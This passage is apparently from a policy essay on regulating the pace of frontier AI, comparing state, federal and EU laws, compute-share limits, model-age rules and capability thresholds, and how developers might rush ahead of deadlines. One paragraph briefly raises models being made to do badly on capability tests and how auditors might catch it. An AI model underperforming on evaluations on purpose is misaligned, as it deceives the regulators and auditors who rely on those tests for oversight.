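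The state laws give developers little reason to finish a model early, because the main duties apply to companies rather than to individual models. Under the RAISE Act, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company that releases a model in December 2026 will still have these duties in January. The audits in Illinois also cover the developer every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California also requires a report with each new or substantially changed frontier model, so a developer that released a model before the law took effect avoided one report.

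The federal bills could create stronger incentives to release early. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. If it exempted models already on sale, a developer that expected a refusal would have good reason to release before the law took effect. The extra incentive may be modest, because the Trump administration already reviews models similarly without a formal law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have less to avoid by releasing early.

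Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could limit how fast capabilities grow or how many resources go into developing frontier models. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait the draft's biggest problem because AI advances so quickly. If a training run took four months, a developer could finish four in that time.

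The draft partly remedies this by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), says this power is for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It would therefore discourage developers from rushing to release the most dangerous models, but not models that might merely fail a later test. The act would also leave stronger state laws in place, so the duties they impose would apply during the wait.

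The sponsors are still taking comments on the text, so they could reduce the incentive further. The simplest change would be to require tests of every frontier model in use on the day the rules begin, no matter when its developer trained it. If they want to exempt older models, they could copy the deforestation regulation and choose a cutoff date that has already passed, such as 19 November 2026, when they published their outline. Neither change would help once a developer had published a model's weights. To prevent a rush to publish them, Congress would need a rule or a freeze on publication that took effect immediately.

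The EU has made the opposite choice for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by exempting most of those already on the market when its requirements begin. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The requirements for the first group had been due to start in August 2026, so companies have gained another 16 months to sell systems that will be exempt.

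The EU left its rules for the most capable general-purpose models unchanged, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. These rules already apply, so developers can no longer rush to act before they take effect.

### Limits on research compute

Several groups have proposed ways to slow frontier AI development directly, which they call pacing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

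These shares are the same for every company, so a company could not raise its allowance by doing more research beforehand. But it could still do some of the research before the limit began. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research without pacing and 20% with it. If this company had six months' notice and raised the share to 76% for that time by serving fewer customers, it would gain as much research compute as it would later be allowed to use in three months. If the limit were 5%, the gain would equal a year's allowance. So a head start is worth more under a stricter limit, although doubling the compute for research does not double the progress.

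AI Futures Project sees a similar problem with a complete pause, in which companies could use their compute only to serve customers. Companies might generate training data before the pause and store it for later. The remedy is a short lead time, and AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a pause with little preparation. The group would use the pause as a stopgap until auditors could check how companies divide their compute, much as the Tahoe planners used their freeze.

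Records from before the announcement would also help, because a regulator could deduct any unusual increase from a company's later allowance. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their compute shares every two weeks, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes one snapshot. But companies that expected a future limit to be a fraction of the share they now reported would have a reason to report a high one, as Chinese refrigerant makers had a reason to produce more. A company that had already slowed voluntarily would get the smallest allowance. Governments could avoid this by promising the same percentages for everyone, or by using only records from before anyone proposed the limit.

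A percentage limit also rewards companies for buying chips, since a company limited to 5% of its compute can do twice as much research if it doubles its compute. AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares, which should cancel some of that advantage. Companies might then make their models do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks and having AI systems review the company's research.

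The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, prefers a yearly cap on each company's research compute, with a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap and a separate limit on single training runs to stop it from putting its whole allowance into one huge run. The post also mentions an argument for starting with a weak version, which politicians would accept more easily, and tightening it as evidence of danger grows. Such gradual tightening resembles the tax path that Sinn warned about, because research done this year would escape next year's tax and the company would keep what it had learned.

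However, starting small would help people learn how to run a system that nobody has run before. AI Futures Project would begin with a 5% minimum for safety research partly to find out which results companies can publish without revealing too much. Governments could get much of this benefit by testing the measurements and audits first and then introducing the full limit in one step. The trial would have to be short, because it would still reveal that a limit was coming.

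### Limits on using new models for research

AI Futures Project's other main idea is to let companies use an AI model for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier. Companies would then have to use old models to develop new ones.

The lead time for such a rule could cause a rush around the announcement instead of the deadline. If the government announced the rule in January and started it in October, a model finished in January would be old enough on the first day. Companies would therefore hurry to finish training soon after the announcement, or before it if they expected the rule. Without any lead time, they would have to go back to models that were already nine months old, and finishing a run early would not help them on the first day. An exemption for models already in use would bring back the rush before the deadline.

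The rule would also need to define carefully when training ends. Otherwise, a company could declare a model finished after the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, and then spend months improving it while the clock ran. To prevent this, any later training that made the model much more capable would have to restart the clock.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a milder version, a legal speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has also postponed the first stage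 of training for its next model from November to January, a delay that Amodei calls "very substantial".

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Companies would gain little by avoiding such a short wait, but that is because it restricts them so little. A 90-day wait could be worth avoiding, so the law should also apply to models that companies finish in the 90 days before it takes effect.

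### Limits based on capability or risk

If a limit applies at a certain level of capability, developers have no deadline to beat. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a series of such limits. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The limits would partly depend on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

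Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this measure ignores the second stage, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A lab that had reached a limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by putting its compute into the second stage. Pachocki suggests combining loss with other measurements, and these would have to cover that stage. Each lab would also decide when to adopt the limits, so it could cross one before promising restraint. A common starting date would prevent this only if models already above the limit had to meet the same conditions.

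AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule deals with existing models more directly. Outside assessors would estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that risk below a threshold, for example 1% a month. The estimate would cover everything the company was doing, so a dangerous model it had rushed to finish would count against the company for as long as it used the model. But the estimates would be subjective. Companies would press the assessors for low numbers, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

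Governments would also have to decide when to begin strict pacing. AI Futures Project is confident that it should start roughly when AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone fall between 2027 and 2030. Announcing the trigger in advance would give every developer an incentive to get as much done as possible before anyone reached it, and give the first to reach it a reason not to disclose that it had. Auditors would therefore need access to the companies' internal models well before that point.
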